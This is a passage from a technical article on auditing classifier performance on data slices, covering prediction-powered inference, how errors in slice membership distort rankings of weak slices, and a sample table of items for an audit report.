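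These methods save labels only if the predictions are good. Poulet et al. (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. When the predictions are uninformative, that number is the same as for an ordinary study. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports that its estimates remained unbiased even when random numbers replaced the predictions.

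Other methods help when the team knows which examples belong to the slice but not whether the model was right about them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) compares the scores that several classifiers give to the same examples and infers the probable correct answers. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled hospital records, the method reduced the error in performance estimates for groups defined by age, race or sex by a factor of 2.4 to 5.3, compared with using the labelled records alone. The advantage shrinks with more labels. For estimates of accuracy across all the main tasks, it fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 1.6 with 100.

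### Comparing many slices

Errors in membership can change which slice looks weakest. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 30% of the members of each of three slices and 10% of all other examples. The same language model builds all three slices, each time finding 95% of the members and wrongly including 2% of non-members.

| Share of the pool that are members | Slice precision | True gap | Measured gap |
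|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 3% | 60% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 10% | 84% | 20 points | 17 points |

The classifier is equally weak on all three concepts, but the most common one seems to have the worst problem. The team should therefore remove the non-members before ranking slices.

Chance also affects which slice ranks last, as it does in an automated search. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this with models trained on US census data. Tomar ignored groups with fewer than 25 people, but the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy still changed about 58% of the time when Tomar repeated the process with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled records.

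When a slice has few labels, labels from other slices can help score it. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses labels from related groups to recalibrate a model's predictions, then corrects the result with each group's own labels. This made the confidence intervals considerably narrower when labels were scarce.

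### What to report

Tomar recommends publishing each figure with the baseline readers need to interpret it, such as how much the figure changes when the audit is repeated. For a single slice, readers also need to know how the team built it and what it might be missing. A report on the repaired slice might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000 comments, with their source and dates |
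| Membership rule | The full text, when the team froze it, and who decided doubtful cases |
| Construction | The searches and models used, and who checked the results |
| Slice | 295 members, after a person removed the non-members |
| Audit | 1,536 random labels from 9,000 unread comments, with no members found |
| Slice recall | At least 95%, with 95% confidence |
| Measured accuracy | 260 of 295, or 88.1% |
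| Possible accuracy on all members in the pool | 83.9% to 88.7% |
| Possible accuracy on similar future comments | 79% to 92% |
| Comparison set | The whole pool, 90% accurate |
| Other slices examined | How many, and why the team chose this one |

The lower end of the range for future comments is the bottom of the Wilson interval calculated as if the classifier got all 15 possible missing members wrong. The upper end is the top of the interval calculated as if it got them all right. The audit and the Wilson interval each have a 5% chance of error, so confidence in the range is at least about 90%.
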